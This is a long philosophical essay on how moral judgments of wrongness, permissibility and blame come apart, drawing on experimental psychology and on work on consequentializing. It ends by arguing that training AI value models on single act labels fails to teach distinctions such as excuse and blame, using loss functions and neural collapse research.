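Most philosophers use "wrong" and "impermissible" for the same verdict, and Cushman's participants seem to have done so too. In *Within your rights*, Murray, Jiménez-Leal and Amaya suspect that the participants did so because of the stories they were given. Nobody has a right to burn a classmate's hand on purpose, and only a nasty person would want to, so such an act is both wrong and impermissible. The researchers ran four experiments, the first in two parts, with 1,438 people in all, using cases in which someone has a right to do something that seems mean.

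Several of the cases come from Driver's work on acts that are bad but permissible. A passenger refuses to change seats so that two newlyweds can sit together. Jamie doesn't offer a kidney to a cousin who will die without it. Sam mows his lawn early on a Sunday, knowing the noise will probably wake the neighbours. Alex wins a trip to Disney World that she doesn't much want, and takes it even though she could have let the money go to hurricane relief. Either the same participants or different ones also read versions in which the person did the generous thing.

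On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated the selfish choices about 36 for goodness and 62 for permissibility on average. Generous choices scored about 50 points higher for goodness but only about 20 points higher for permissibility. When Murray and colleagues replaced "good" and "bad" with "right" and "wrong", participants rated the selfish choices 8 points from neutral towards "wrong", but 13 points from neutral towards "permissible".

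These acts might seem merely rude, so the second experiment added cases with more at stake. In one, a woman wakes in hospital to find that a doctor has connected her to a stranger, who will probably die if she unplugs herself before the month ends. In another, a landowner declines to share his well with a town in a drought. People rated the selfish choices as bad by 16 points, permissible by 14 and blameworthy by 14. But in the third experiment, people were unsure whether such choices deserved blame.

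Murray and colleagues infer from average ratings that people judge some acts to be both wrong and permissible, but averages can show this pattern even when no individual makes both judgments. Suppose half the participants give an act 20 for rightness and 45 for permissibility, and the other half give it 55 and 95. The averages are 37.5 and 70, so the act comes out as wrong but permissible, although the first half rated it wrong and impermissible and the second half rated it right and permissible. A count of how many individuals judged the act both wrong and permissible would be better evidence.

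Their explanation is that judgments of permissibility follow people's rights while judgments of wrongness follow character. For example, having a right to your seat makes it permissible to stay there when two newlyweds ask you to move, but staying shows that you are selfish. In the third experiment, the more strongly participants thought that someone had a right to act as she did, the more permissible they rated the act (a coefficient of 4.2, with several other ratings held constant). Their views about rights had no detectable effect on how right or wrong they thought the act was (−0.2). In the fourth, thinking that a good person would do such a thing predicted judging it right (7.5) but had no detectable effect on judgments of permissibility (1.5).

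This is plausible, but the finding about rights may be less informative than it looks. "She has a right to do it" can be just another way of saying that it is permissible, in which case it is no surprise that the answers go together. The result about character is more interesting because it suggests that people who call the passenger's refusal "wrong" are partly judging the passenger. Philosophers who think every wrong act is impermissible can still say that these people mean "bad of him". But the result means we can't assume that someone who calls an act wrong also thinks it impermissible.

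People may also hear "impermissible" partly as a legal word. In *It's not right but it's permitted*, Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017) gave 660 people dilemmas in which someone could commit a small moral transgression to prevent a larger harm. Each participant judged three versions of a dilemma. In one the transgression was legal, in another it carried a four-year jail sentence, and the third didn't mention the law. Participants said whether the act was wrong, blameworthy, impermissible and unacceptable, whether the agent should do it, and whether it was the best action.

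The law affected every answer. On a seven-point scale of condemnation, the averages were about 3.4 when the act was legal, 3.9 when the story didn't mention the law and 4.4 when the act was a crime. The effect was largest for "impermissible", where the law explained 3.1% of the variation, compared with 1.5% to 1.8% for the other terms. That is a small difference, and it disappeared when Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal analysed the results by dilemma instead of by participant. Since the three versions differed only in what they said about the law, participants could also easily have guessed that it was supposed to matter. (Their paper describes Cushman's finding the wrong way round, with blame depending on mental states and wrongness on harm.)

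### Malle's four kinds of judgment

In *Moral Judgments*, a review of the psychological research, Malle (2021) sorts moral judgments into four kinds, which differ in what they apply to and how much information they require.

| Kind | Typical words | What it is usually about | Information it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Good, bad | Anything | The behaviour and its outcome |
| Norm judgment | Permissible, forbidden, required | An intentional act not yet performed | The act |
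| Wrongness judgment | Morally wrong | An intentional act already performed | The act and the agent's mental states |
| Blame judgment | Blame, blameworthy | A person, for an intentional act or for unintentional behaviour and its outcome | Outcome, causation, intention, other mental states, and whether she could and should have prevented it |

Norm judgments guide people who are still deciding what to do, so they normally don't take the agent's reasons into account. Wrongness judgments are about what someone has already done, and her reasons can overturn them. It is wrong for a father to hurt his daughter, but not if he is pulling sea urchin spines out of her foot. Blame judgments also cover accidents. Someone may deserve blame for accidental harm if she could have prevented it and was obliged to.

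Some of the evidence for the scheme comes from how people talk. In a sample of 100 uses of "morally wrong" from a large collection of American English, Malle found only one that arguably described something unintentional. This counts against Mason's claim that Adam acts wrongly when he accidentally breaks his friend's vase, at least if the claim is about how people ordinarily use the word "wrong". Mason could reply that people rarely mention the wrongness of accidents because they have no reason to dwell on it.

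In one experiment that Malle describes, people judged the theft of clothes worth $1,000. Whether the thief was their mother, a classmate or a foreigner affected how bad they thought the theft was, but not how morally wrong they thought it was. In another experiment, 65% of participants said that it was permissible to switch a trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. Among other participants, who read that the agent had switched it, 49% said the decision was morally wrong. If "wrong" meant "not permissible", we would expect about 35%. Because 65% and 49% add up to 114%, at least 14 people in every 100 would have called the switch both permissible and wrong if the groups were alike.

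Requiring everyone to answer yes or no avoids the problem with averaged ratings. But one group judged an act before it was done and the other judged it afterwards, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the word and how much to the timing. Malle admits that nobody has systematically compared norm judgments with wrongness judgments. The distinction between those two is the weakest part of the scheme, and the distinction between wrongness and blame is better supported.

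### When people consider the agent's mind

Even for a single kind of judgment, the weight people give to mental states varies. In *Mental states*, Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) review when these states matter. When children judge whether something was naughty, they begin to distinguish accidents from deliberate harms at about four or five, but their views about punishment depend on outcomes until about seven. This fits Cushman's idea that two processes are involved. Young children may also simply expect people to be careful, since they judge an accident more harshly if the person took no care.

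Adults under mental strain also judge accidental harms more harshly, though they can still tell which harms were accidental. People over 60 judge accidents more harshly than younger adults do, apparently because they are more likely to see negligence. When strong partisans in the United States learned that someone had broken a norm by accident or for a good reason, they reduced their blame less if that person supported the other party.

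In a study of ten communities, people in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine paid more attention to mental states than people in eight small-scale societies did. But how much mental states mattered also varied from story to story within every society, so Kupfer and colleagues warn against dividing cultures into those that consider intentions and those that don't. They also question the common claim that intentions matter less for disgusting acts than for other acts. In more recent studies that gave the same information about intent for both kinds of act, intentions mattered equally.

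Kupfer and colleagues think people consider an agent's mind when the benefits of judging accurately outweigh the effort and the social risks. They see the same pattern in the law, which often doesn't require proof of a guilty mind when such proof is hard to get or an activity is very dangerous. This account fits the findings, but it would also fit many others unless researchers can measure these benefits and burdens beforehand. A more modest conclusion is that a person may answer the same question about the same accident more harshly when she is tired or in a hurry.

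### Are the gaps only effects of wording?

O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong gave people 15 stories and asked whether the acts were "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". People were more willing to call an act wrong or inappropriate than forbidden or blameworthy, but the differences were small enough that O'Hara and colleagues considered it legitimate to compare studies that use different words. A sceptic could say that all the gaps described above are quirks of vocabulary, since people are known to be more reluctant to "forbid" something than to "not allow" it.

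One reply is that if "wrong" and "blameworthy" mean different things, changing the word should change the answer. Cushman's results help distinguish a difference in meaning from a quirk of wording, because "wrong" and "forbidden" are quite different words, as are "blame" and "punish", yet people gave similar weight to the outcome within each pair. He also considered whether people had taken "blame" in a purely causal sense, as when we blame the rain for a cancelled picnic. This can't explain the answers about punishment, because "punish" has no purely causal sense.

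Malle suggests that studies like O'Hara's found so little because they asked about past acts and used rating scales, which may have led participants to treat "permissible" as another word for "not wrong". Murray and colleagues reply that their own studies did the same and still found a gap. They think the choice of cases matters more, and their results support this, because no similar gap appeared in dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others.

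Another objection is that experimenters create these distinctions by asking several questions at once. If somebody asks you whether an act was wrong and then whether it was permissible, you may assume she wants different answers. This can't explain Cushman's results, since each of his participants answered only one kind of question. The objection is more serious for Murray and colleagues, whose participants rated each act on several scales. But Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal's participants answered six questions about each dilemma and gave much the same ratings for "wrong", "blame" and "impermissible", so asking many questions isn't enough to produce a large gap.

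The order of the questions may still matter. *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation* describes an experiment on whether thinking about wrongness first changes what people say about punishment, and vice versa. Questions about punishment may be more ambiguous, because people answering them consider both intention and outcome, which can support different answers. Malle, citing the experiment, reports that earlier judgments of wrongness influence recommendations of punishment more than earlier recommendations of punishment influence judgments of wrongness. Researchers therefore have a reason to ask different people each question, or at least to vary the order.

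People also answer a different question when the one they are asked doesn't suit the case. In one study, participants rated how permissible various events were, including bad accidents. It is unclear what it would mean for an accident to be permissible, and Malle suspects that many participants instead rated how much the person was to blame. If so, a researcher who took the ratings at face value would mistake judgments of blame for judgments of permissibility.

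Small changes in the wording of a question can also change children's moral judgments. *Intention Attribution and the Development of Moral Evaluation* describes a study in which preschoolers heard about Anne, who hits an animal by accident. They judged by the outcome when asked whether it is okay for Anne to hit an animal, but were more likely to consider her intention when asked whether she is good, bad or just okay.

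The question put to an annotator, who labels cases, partly determines which distinction her answer records. She may answer that it was wrong of a passenger to keep his seat, because he was selfish, but also that he was allowed to keep it, because the seat was his. Neither answer shows how much she blames him.

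## Whether verdicts on later acts can recover the distinctions

Asking several kinds of question about a case is one way to record what a single verdict leaves out. It may be simpler to give verdicts on later acts as well, since paying, apologising and blaming are acts too. The guest and the hiker both acted permissibly when they broke the cabin window, but if both then refuse to pay for the pane, the hiker does wrong and the guest does not. A complete list of verdicts, covering every act in every possible history, would seem to contain all the distinctions.

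The example of the six people at the cabin shows only that we can't work out blame, debts or regret from the verdict on *one* act, so it doesn't answer this objection.

### A test for recoverability

Let V(a | c) be the verdict on doing some later act a after case c. The later act can be anyone's: the agent's, the victim's or a bystander's. A distinction D is recoverable if any two cases that differ in D also differ in the verdict on some later act:

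if D(c) ≠ D(c′), then V(a | c) ≠ V(a | c′) for at least one a.

Four of the people at the cabin show how this works.

| Later act | Guest | Hiker | Vandal | Tenant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to pay for the pane | Permissible | Impermissible (disputed) | Impermissible | Disputed |
| Never telling the owner who broke it | Permissible | Impermissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| Refusing to admit having done wrong | Permissible | Permissible | Impermissible | Disputed |
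| The owner's shouting at the person, knowing all the facts | Impermissible | Impermissible | Permissible | Impermissible |

The guest's and the hiker's acts received the same verdict on both readings of "wrong", but the verdicts on whether each should tell the owner differ, and probably also those on whether each should pay. The vandal's and the tenant's acts received the same objective verdict, but it is permissible for the owner to shout at the vandal and not at the tenant.

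The test is too easy to pass. Lying is normally wrong, and if two cases differ in any way, a well-informed person could truthfully assert something in one case that would be a lie in the other. Every difference would then be recoverable, even one in the number of panes in the window. We should therefore exclude acts of stating the fact we want to recover, because someone deciding whether it is honest to call the vandal blameworthy must already know whether he is.

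Passing the test means only that some rule leads from the full set of verdicts to D, and we may not know the rule. For example, if it is wrong for someone not to hand over $40, we can't tell from that verdict alone whether she damaged something, made a promise or lost a bet.

### Payment and apology

Verdicts on later acts can largely capture what a person owes in compensation. Owing somebody $40 consists mostly in its being wrong not to pay him $40. The verdicts even determine the amount, because paying $30 would still be wrong and paying $40 would not.

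The list does have to include histories that never happen. A penniless hiker does nothing wrong by not paying today, and neither does the guest. They differ only in what each would have to do if she came into money.

Apology is harder to capture with verdicts on later acts. Those verdicts do differ in one way, since the hiker may refuse to admit wrongdoing and the vandal may not. But a vandal who recites a perfect apology while privately despising the owner hasn't properly apologised, and he can't put this right just by deciding to. The list of verdicts covers whether he must say the words, but not whether he means them.

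An apology can also be impermissible in the circumstances even when there is a great deal to apologise for. A man who has terrorised his former wife should not send her a letter if it would frighten her. We could ask instead what he would have to do if she said she wanted to hear from him. This often works, but it uses a long list of imaginary histories to stand in for a simple fact about what he did to her.

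### Blaming and being blameworthy

It can be permissible to blame someone who is not blameworthy, and impermissible to blame someone who is.

Suppose the vandal's companion broke a window in another cabin an hour earlier and isn't sorry. If he lectures the vandal about respecting other people's property, the vandal can reasonably tell him to be quiet. The companion lacks *standing* to blame because he is a hypocrite, meaning that he isn't entitled to blame the vandal, whatever the vandal deserves. The vandal is still just as guilty. Conversely, if a gunman will shoot a hostage unless you shout at the tenant about the window, you may shout at her, though she is blameless.

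A defender of the test can instead choose a critic who knows all the facts, has never done anything similar, has a legitimate interest in the matter, and can speak without any further effects. If she may rebuke the agent, he is blameworthy, and how harshly she may do so shows how blameworthy he is. This gives the right result even for Alfred, whose wife recovers and never learns that he meant to poison her. A fully informed friend may rebuke Alfred, but may not rebuke a husband who gave his wife the same medicine out of love.

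But each of these conditions removes a reason for or against a rebuke other than whether the agent deserves it. Once they all hold, the only question left is whether blame is fitting. Whoever gives the verdict has to answer that first, so this is close to the loophole about honest statements. And if Wallace is right that blame is resentment or indignation, a person can blame somebody without doing anything.

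### Regret and its expression

Regret isn't an act, though it affects which acts are right. The faultless lorry driver shouldn't refuse to see the child's parents if they ask for him, whereas a driver whose journey was uneventful has no such choice to make.

But if the child was an orphan whom nobody knew, and the authorities have already buried her, the lorry driver has no one to visit, write to or pay. His later acts may then get the same verdicts as the other driver's, although only he has reason to lie awake. If he ought at least to visit the grave, it is because he has something to grieve over, and a visit without feeling would miss the point.

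So regret probably fails the test, and blameworthiness passes it only with help. Even if every distinction did make a difference to some verdict on the list, people with the same complete list could still disagree about what those differences mean.

### Frederick's two theories of the hiker

In *Permissible Right-Infringement, Part 3*, Frederick compares two theories of what the hiker does. On the infringement theory, which he shares with Thomson, the hiker permissibly infringes the owner's right. Frederick adds that she wrongs the owner by doing so, which is why she must make amends. Frick denies that she wrongs him. On the rival theory, which Frederick finds in Gerald Gaus, the storm narrows the owner's right to a *liability-right* that the hiker not raid his cabin without compensating him. On this theory, if she pays, she hasn't infringed any right or wronged anyone.

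Mark Friedman, commenting on the article, asked whether two philosophers could make identical moral judgments and still take opposite sides. Frederick replied that they could, because both theories permit and forbid the same acts, or would after some adjustment. A supporter of liability-rights can write into the owner's right whatever the infringement theory requires of the hiker afterwards. If she must acknowledge what she did as well as pay, for example, the owner has a right that nobody raid his cabin without doing both. Friedman himself suggested something similar.

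The theories still differ on what happened to the owner. On the infringement theory, he can look back and think that the hiker permissibly wronged him and later put it right. On the liability-right theory, she never wronged him, but he can't know that while he waits for the money, because it depends on whether she will pay. Frederick thinks this misdescribes how owners feel. He may be right about most owners, but Friedman imagines one who receives $1,000 and thinks he has done well out of it.

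The two theories have different rules for inferring wrongs from verdicts. On the infringement theory, a duty to make amends shows that the hiker has wronged the owner, while on the liability-right theory only a failure to pay shows this. "She wronged him" could therefore be recovered from the verdicts on either theory, but someone who had only the verdicts, and not the theory, would not know whether it was true.

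### Finding a consequentialist theory with the same verdicts

The much larger dispute over act-consequentialism raises the same issue. Act-consequentialists hold that an act is permissible if and only if no available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome. This seems to give the wrong answer about promises. Most people think Abe shouldn't break a promise even to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs, yet two broken promises are presumably worse than one.

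To *consequentialize* a rival theory is to find a ranking of outcomes that produces the rival's verdicts. Portmore's recipe, in *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007), is to take whatever the rival theory treats as relevant to whether acts are permissible and treat it as relevant to how outcomes rank. The ranking usually has to be relative to the agent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains. For example, Abe should rank the outcome in which he alone keeps his promise above the one in which he alone breaks it, though a bystander need not.

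The recipe also works for the hiker. In a storm, she can rank breaking in and paying equally with staying outside, and both above breaking in and never paying. This gives a third theory with the same verdicts but no mention of rights.

Portmore argues that we can consequentialize any plausible theory. James Dreier agrees but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Structures of normative theories* (1993), he argued that the contrast between agent-neutral and agent-centred theories matters more than the one between consequentialist and non-consequentialist theories. In later work, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a theory and its consequentialist counterpart are mere notational variants, like 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit. His reason, adapted from Philippa Foot, is that we have no idea of a good outcome apart from our idea of what to choose. If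 this is right, Frederick's dispute with Gaus may be empty as well.

Portmore thinks theories with the same verdicts can still differ on what *makes* acts right, and that consequentialists have the more attractive explanation. S. Andrew Schroeder points out in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* that Portmore and Dreier can't both be right, because if a theory and its counterpart are really one theory, neither can be more attractive than the other.

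Mark Schroeder attacks the claim that the counterpart is attractive. People are drawn to consequentialism by the thought that it is always permissible to bring about the best outcome. In *Not So Promising After All* (2006), he denies that Portmore's kind of view has this appeal. He developed the criticism in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and 'Good'* (2007). According to S. Andrew Schroeder, that paper's main point is that being "good relative to" someone has no clear connection to being good. A ranking on which Abe prefers two broken promises to one may fit our verdicts about him, but it has little to do with producing the best outcome.

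Paul Hurley goes further in *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?*, arguing that we can't consequentialize even standard rivals such as Kant's and Aristotle's ethics. Either the ranking leaves out something the original theory counts as relevant, so that the verdicts differ, or it includes everything relevant and is no longer consequentialist in any substantive sense.

Moral dilemmas are another obstacle. Sophie can save one of her two children, save the other, or refuse to choose, in which case both are killed. If all three options are wrong, the outcome of each must rank below the outcome of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proposal to allow circular rankings, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But a circle here would rank refusing to choose above saving one of the children. Dreier replies that theories with such dilemmas are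 implausible anyway.

These objections don't help anyone who hopes to recover the distinctions from verdicts. Even if Hurley is right about consequentialism, the recipe can also recast theories in other forms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how to "Kantianize" utilitarianism by assuming that an act respects humanity if and only if it produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The resulting theory gives the same verdicts as utilitarianism but explains them differently.

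If Dreier is right that verdicts are all that matters in a moral theory, then a complete list of verdicts leaves nothing out. But this holds only if goodness has no role except to pick out what we should choose. S. Andrew Schroeder suggests that goodness might also bear on attitudes such as desire, hope and regret, which are not directly subject to verdicts of this kind. The lorry driver case supports Schroeder's suggestion, because the driver should think it terrible that the child died, although he never had a choice to make.

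Consequentialists even rely on such attitudes to defend their rankings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, those who let Abe favour his own promise think he has a special responsibility for his promises, so he should blame himself more harshly for breaking one than for letting Bert and Carl each break theirs. The encyclopedia says they therefore aren't simply adjusting the ranking to get the right answer.

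### Dietrich and List on what verdicts leave undetermined

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, set out the general point formally. They represent a theory's verdicts by a function that picks out the permissible options in each situation K. They explain these verdicts by a *reasons structure*, which has two parts. One is a set N(K) of the properties that matter in situation K. The other is a relation that fixes which sets of properties outweigh which others. Let N(x, K) be the set of relevant properties that option x has in K. Then

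x is permissible in K if and only if N(x, K) outweighs or ties with N(y, K) for every available option y.

A reasons structure determines the verdicts, but the same verdicts may fit several structures. One can put Frederick's two theories in this form by treating each option as a whole plan. Frederick thinks the hiker may also stay outside, because she can release herself from her duty to save her own life.

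| Situation | Plan | Verdict | What counts on the infringement theory | What counts on the liability-right theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | Break in, pay later | Permissible | Infringes a right, saves a life, makes amends | Nothing |
| Storm | Break in, never pay | Impermissible | Infringes a right, saves a life | Breaks in without paying |
| Storm | Stay outside | Permissible | Nothing | Nothing |
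| Fine day | Break in, pay later | Impermissible | Infringes a right, makes amends | Breaks in without permission |
| Fine day | Break in, never pay | Impermissible | Infringes a right | Breaks in without permission |
| Fine day | Leave the cabin alone | Permissible | Nothing | Nothing |

On the infringement theory, the same three properties matter whether or not there is a storm. A plan with all three ranks equally with a plan that has none, and the other combinations in the table rank lower. On the liability-right theory, a storm changes which property matters. Dietrich and List show that we can't use verdicts to decide between theories that differ in this way. If a theory has a reasons structure in which different properties matter in different situations, it also has one that gives the same verdicts and in which the same properties matter in every situation.

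Verdicts do rule out some explanations. Dietrich and List use Amartya Sen's example of a dinner party where it is greedy to take the biggest slice of cake. If there is a big slice, a medium one and a small one, you may take the medium or the small one. If there are only the medium and the small, you must take the small one. No ranking of the slices produces both verdicts, because the medium and small slices would have to tie in the first situation but not in the second. So the verdicts must also depend on how a slice compares with the others on offer.

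We can recover a ranking by treating "the medium slice when there was a bigger one" and "the medium slice when it was the biggest" as different options. Dietrich and List prove that this always works, but the resulting ranking only restates the verdicts one at a time. We can rule out such redescriptions by counting only reasonably natural properties. That makes the verdicts more informative, but we need some judgment about what could matter morally before we can say which properties are natural.

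They compare the problem to one in science, where two theories may fit all the same observations. A scientist who wants only accurate predictions can use either theory, but one who wants to know what is really going on needs more than a fit with the observations.

### Does someone deciding what to do need more than verdicts?

Frederick admits that if we were being purely pragmatic, we wouldn't care which of his two theories we used. A hiker with the complete list could look up whether to break the window, how much to pay and what to put in her note. She would act the same whether she had wronged the owner or had only come under a duty to pay. Some philosophers consequentialize for similarly practical reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seth Lazar does it only so that he can use decision theory to apply his non-consequentialist views to cases where people lack information.

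One answer is that what we ought to do later depends on what we have infringed. A hiker who remembers only that it was permissible to break in won't know the next morning that she should leave a note. She also has to remember that the window belonged to a stranger who never agreed to the break-in. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the verdict on each act is enough, but it doesn't work against someone with the complete list of verdicts, which includes an entry for the next morning in every history.

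A more promising argument is that permissible options can differ in what the agent owes afterwards. Suppose there is a locked cabin nearby and, a mile further on, a cabin whose owner keeps it open for walkers. The extra mile is dangerous enough that the hiker may break into the locked cabin, but not so dangerous that she must. Both choices are permissible, so she needs some other way to decide. She can learn from the list that she would have to pay for the window, but a rich hiker who doesn't mind paying might still walk the extra mile to avoid breaking the window.

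Much more than a window can be at stake. On Frick's account, someone who pushes a man off a bridge to stop a trolley may act permissibly and still wrong him. If not pushing is also permissible, the person deciding might choose not to push because it would wrong the man. One could expand the list of verdicts to say which permissible acts are morally better than others, but the person deciding would still want to know what is bad about pushing.

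The best answer, however, is that nobody has a complete list of verdicts. People making real decisions have verdicts on a limited number of cases and need reasons to extend them to new ones. Suppose two theories both give a stranger's preventable death a score of −100 and a kept promise a score of 0 if nobody is hurt. One gives a broken promise −10 and the other gives it −60. Both imply that you should break a promise if a stranger will otherwise die, and keep it if nobody is in danger. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the stranger will die unless you break your promise. Keeping it has an expected score of 0.3 × −100 = −30 on both theories, so you should break it on the first theory and keep it on the second. Verdicts on cases where you know all the facts can't show which theory to follow here, because they don't show how bad a broken promise is compared with a death.

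A change in someone's beliefs can have a similar effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a utilitarian with a believer who thinks that we should do God's will, and that God wills us to produce the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. They agree about every act, but if the believer became convinced that God wills us to torture children for fun, he would have to conclude that we should do so, and the utilitarian would not.

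Frederick's two theories also differ in how well they guide us in new cases. Suppose a hiker pushes the money under the door and leaves without a word, and nobody has considered such a case before. If she has wronged the owner, that is an obvious reason to think she owes him some acknowledgement. If he had only a right to be paid, there is no such reason until somebody adds a clause about acknowledgement, and whoever adds it would first need to know whether she owes him one.

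Frederick compares such clauses to epicycles, the small extra circles that astronomers once added to their models of the planets' circular orbits around the earth. Each one explained only the observation that had made it necessary. Friedman replied that the clauses aren't ad hoc, because the theory starts from the principle that someone who acts permissibly can't infringe anyone's rights, and each clause applies this principle to a particular case. This reply defends the theory's consistency, and Frederick called it a good defence. But Thomson's objection to specificationists applies here too. A hiker outside the cabin in a blizzard still has to work out what is permissible, so rights that depend on the answer can't help her decide.

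## Why training on act labels does not fix the distinctions

Developers can't give a value model a complete list of verdicts. They train it on a limited number of described acts, usually with one label each, and hope it will judge new acts sensibly. If the labels cover only whether acts are wrong, this training doesn't teach the model to judge blame, regret or debts correctly, though it may learn some of these distinctions elsewhere.

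### What the loss depends on

Take the training example "I threw a stone through a stranger's window for fun", with the label "wrong". Training on it has four steps:

1. The network turns the sentence into a list of numbers, h, which is its *representation* of the sentence.
2. The last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to give a score, s = w·h. The logistic function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), converts the score into a probability that the label is "wrong".
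3. A loss function compares this probability with the label. When the label is "wrong", the usual loss is −ln σ(s), which is close to 0 if the probability is close to 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.
4. An optimiser works out how a small change in each of the network's parameters would affect the loss, and adjusts them all slightly to reduce it.

Developers repeat this over thousands of examples. What they are trying to minimise is the average loss,

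L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where θ stands for the parameters, xᵢ for the i-th description, yᵢ for its label and f_θ(xᵢ) for the model's output. The parameters affect L only through the outputs on the labelled acts. So two models that give the same outputs on those acts have the same loss, however much they differ on blame or repair.

For example, let h contain two numbers. The first is 1 if the agent damaged a stranger's property without permission, and the second is 1 if she had an excuse. Model A represents the vandal as (1, 0) and the tenant as (1, 1), while model B represents both as (1, 0). If both models have the weights (4, 0), each gives both acts a score of 4, a probability of 0.98 and, with objective labels, a loss of 0.018. Only model A's h distinguishes the two people, but its loss is no lower. Another thousand examples of vandals and tenants wouldn't help, because they would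 add the same amount to both models' losses.

Training doesn't choose at random among models with equal loss, because the optimiser starts from particular parameters and reaches some models more easily than others. Whether a trained model represents excuses therefore depends on its starting point and design. The labels don't settle it, so we have to look inside the model to find out. A larger dataset will distinguish models that disagree on the new acts, but no number of labelled acts can distinguish models that reach the same verdict on every act with equal confidence.

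Comparing acts in pairs doesn't avoid the problem. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced the ETHICS dataset, part of which consists of pairs of scenarios ranked by how pleasant they are for the person in them. They trained models to give each scenario a score U, using the loss −log σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂)), where s₁ is the more pleasant scenario. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change the loss. Annotators could rank acts by wrongness in the same way. But agents whose acts do equal harm can deserve different amounts of blame, as the two liars in Johansson Werkmäster's example show.

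### How much one label leaves out

We can measure in bits how much information a label leaves out. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and it takes log₂ n bits to tell n equally likely cases apart.

If the six people at the cabin are equally likely, it takes log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits to tell them apart. An objective label classes the acts of the guest, the hiker and the thief as permissible, and those of the vandal, the tenant and the child as impermissible, though some would dispute the child's classification. The label therefore gives one bit, and log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits remain. An evidence-relative label swaps the thief and the tenant but still splits the six people three and three, so it also leaves 1.58 bits.

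| Labels | Bits gained | Bits still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 1 | 1.58 |
| Evidence-relative | 1 | 1.58 |
| Both | 1.92 | 0.67 |

Even with both labels, the guest is labeled the same as the hiker, and the vandal the same as the child, so we would need one more bit of information in four of the six cases to tell them apart.

The two kinds of label leave out the same amount of information, but not the same information. Suppose that the thief and the vandal are blameworthy and the other four people are not. On the objective label, one of the three people who acted permissibly is blameworthy, and so is one of the three who acted impermissibly, so this label gives no information about blame. The evidence-relative label gives half the information needed to identify who is blameworthy (0.46 of 0.92 bits), because everyone who acted permissibly on this label is blameless. We still can't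 tell which of the other three is the blameless child and which are the thief and the vandal.

These figures depend on a set of cases chosen to be hard. In a dataset where 45% of the cases are like the guest's, 45% are like the vandal's, and each of the other four kinds makes up 2.5%, an objective label would leave only 0.57 bits missing. Average accuracy would be a poor test of models on such a dataset, because a model that treated every permissible act like the guest's and every impermissible act like the vandal's would be right about blame and debts at least 90% of the time without distinguishing either from the verdict.

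### Three ways to lose a distinction

Information that is missing from the label may still be in the model, because the description often contains it. If the tenant writes "the letting agent sent me to the wrong cabin", her excuse is part of what goes into the network. So "losing" a distinction can mean any of three things:

- The label doesn't determine the distinction, because cases that differ in it get the same label.
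- The model doesn't represent it, because those cases have the same internal representation.
- The model represents it but doesn't use it, because the difference between the representations has no effect on the output.

The cabin calculation shows only that the label doesn't determine who has an excuse. Model A represents excuses but doesn't use them, and model B doesn't represent them.

To repair model A, a developer could leave its network alone and use a few labelled examples to train new weights, such as (0, 4), that detect excuses. This would not work for model B, because no weights can give different scores to identical representations. Real networks have room for many unused distinctions. BERT-base, one of the language models that Hendrycks and colleagues trained, represents each word or part of a word with 768 numbers. A single score computed from these numbers varies along only one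 direction, so two cases could differ in the other 767 without changing the score.

A model may also use a distinction for one output but not another. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) reports that language models judge patients' responsibility for their behaviour much as people do, but refuse to act on those judgments in healthcare decisions.

### Neural collapse

A phenomenon called *neural collapse* may prevent a trained model from representing excuses. In 2020, Vardan Papyan and two colleagues studied image classifiers that were trained long after they stopped making mistakes on the training examples. They found that the last-layer representations of examples with the same label had converged towards a single point.

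*Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) describes how the average representations for the different labels also end up equally far from their common centre and at equal angles to one another. The last layer's weights line up with these averages, so the classifier in effect picks the label whose average is nearest. With only two labels, every case would end up at one of two points on opposite sides of the centre. If these labels were objective verdicts, the vandal, the tenant and the child would all be at the same point.

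To measure collapse, researchers compare the variation among examples with the same label (Σ_W) with the variation between the labels' averages (Σ_B). For C labels, the usual measure is

NC₁ = (1/C) Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix and † marks a kind of inverse. If the collapse is complete, NC₁ falls to 0.

Theorists explain collapse with a simplified model in which the optimiser can set each representation freely, subject to a penalty on its squared length. The vandal's representation in model A, (1, 0), has a squared length of 1, and the tenant's, (1, 1), has a squared length of 2. The second number doesn't affect the score, so the optimiser can reduce the penalty by setting it to 0, which turns model A into model B.

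But Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) point out in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* that this explanation ignores the input, from which real networks have to compute their representations. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after merging the classes in pairs, so that airplanes and dogs, for example, shared a label. By the usual measures collapse did occur, and the representations formed five clusters. But each cluster contained two smaller ones, which matched the original classes and were still there after 1,000 passes through the data.

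Yang and colleagues then split each of the five clusters in two with a clustering algorithm that had no access to the original labels, and used the results to train a new last layer. With that layer, the network sorted test images into the original ten classes with 93% accuracy, nearly as well as a network trained on all ten labels.

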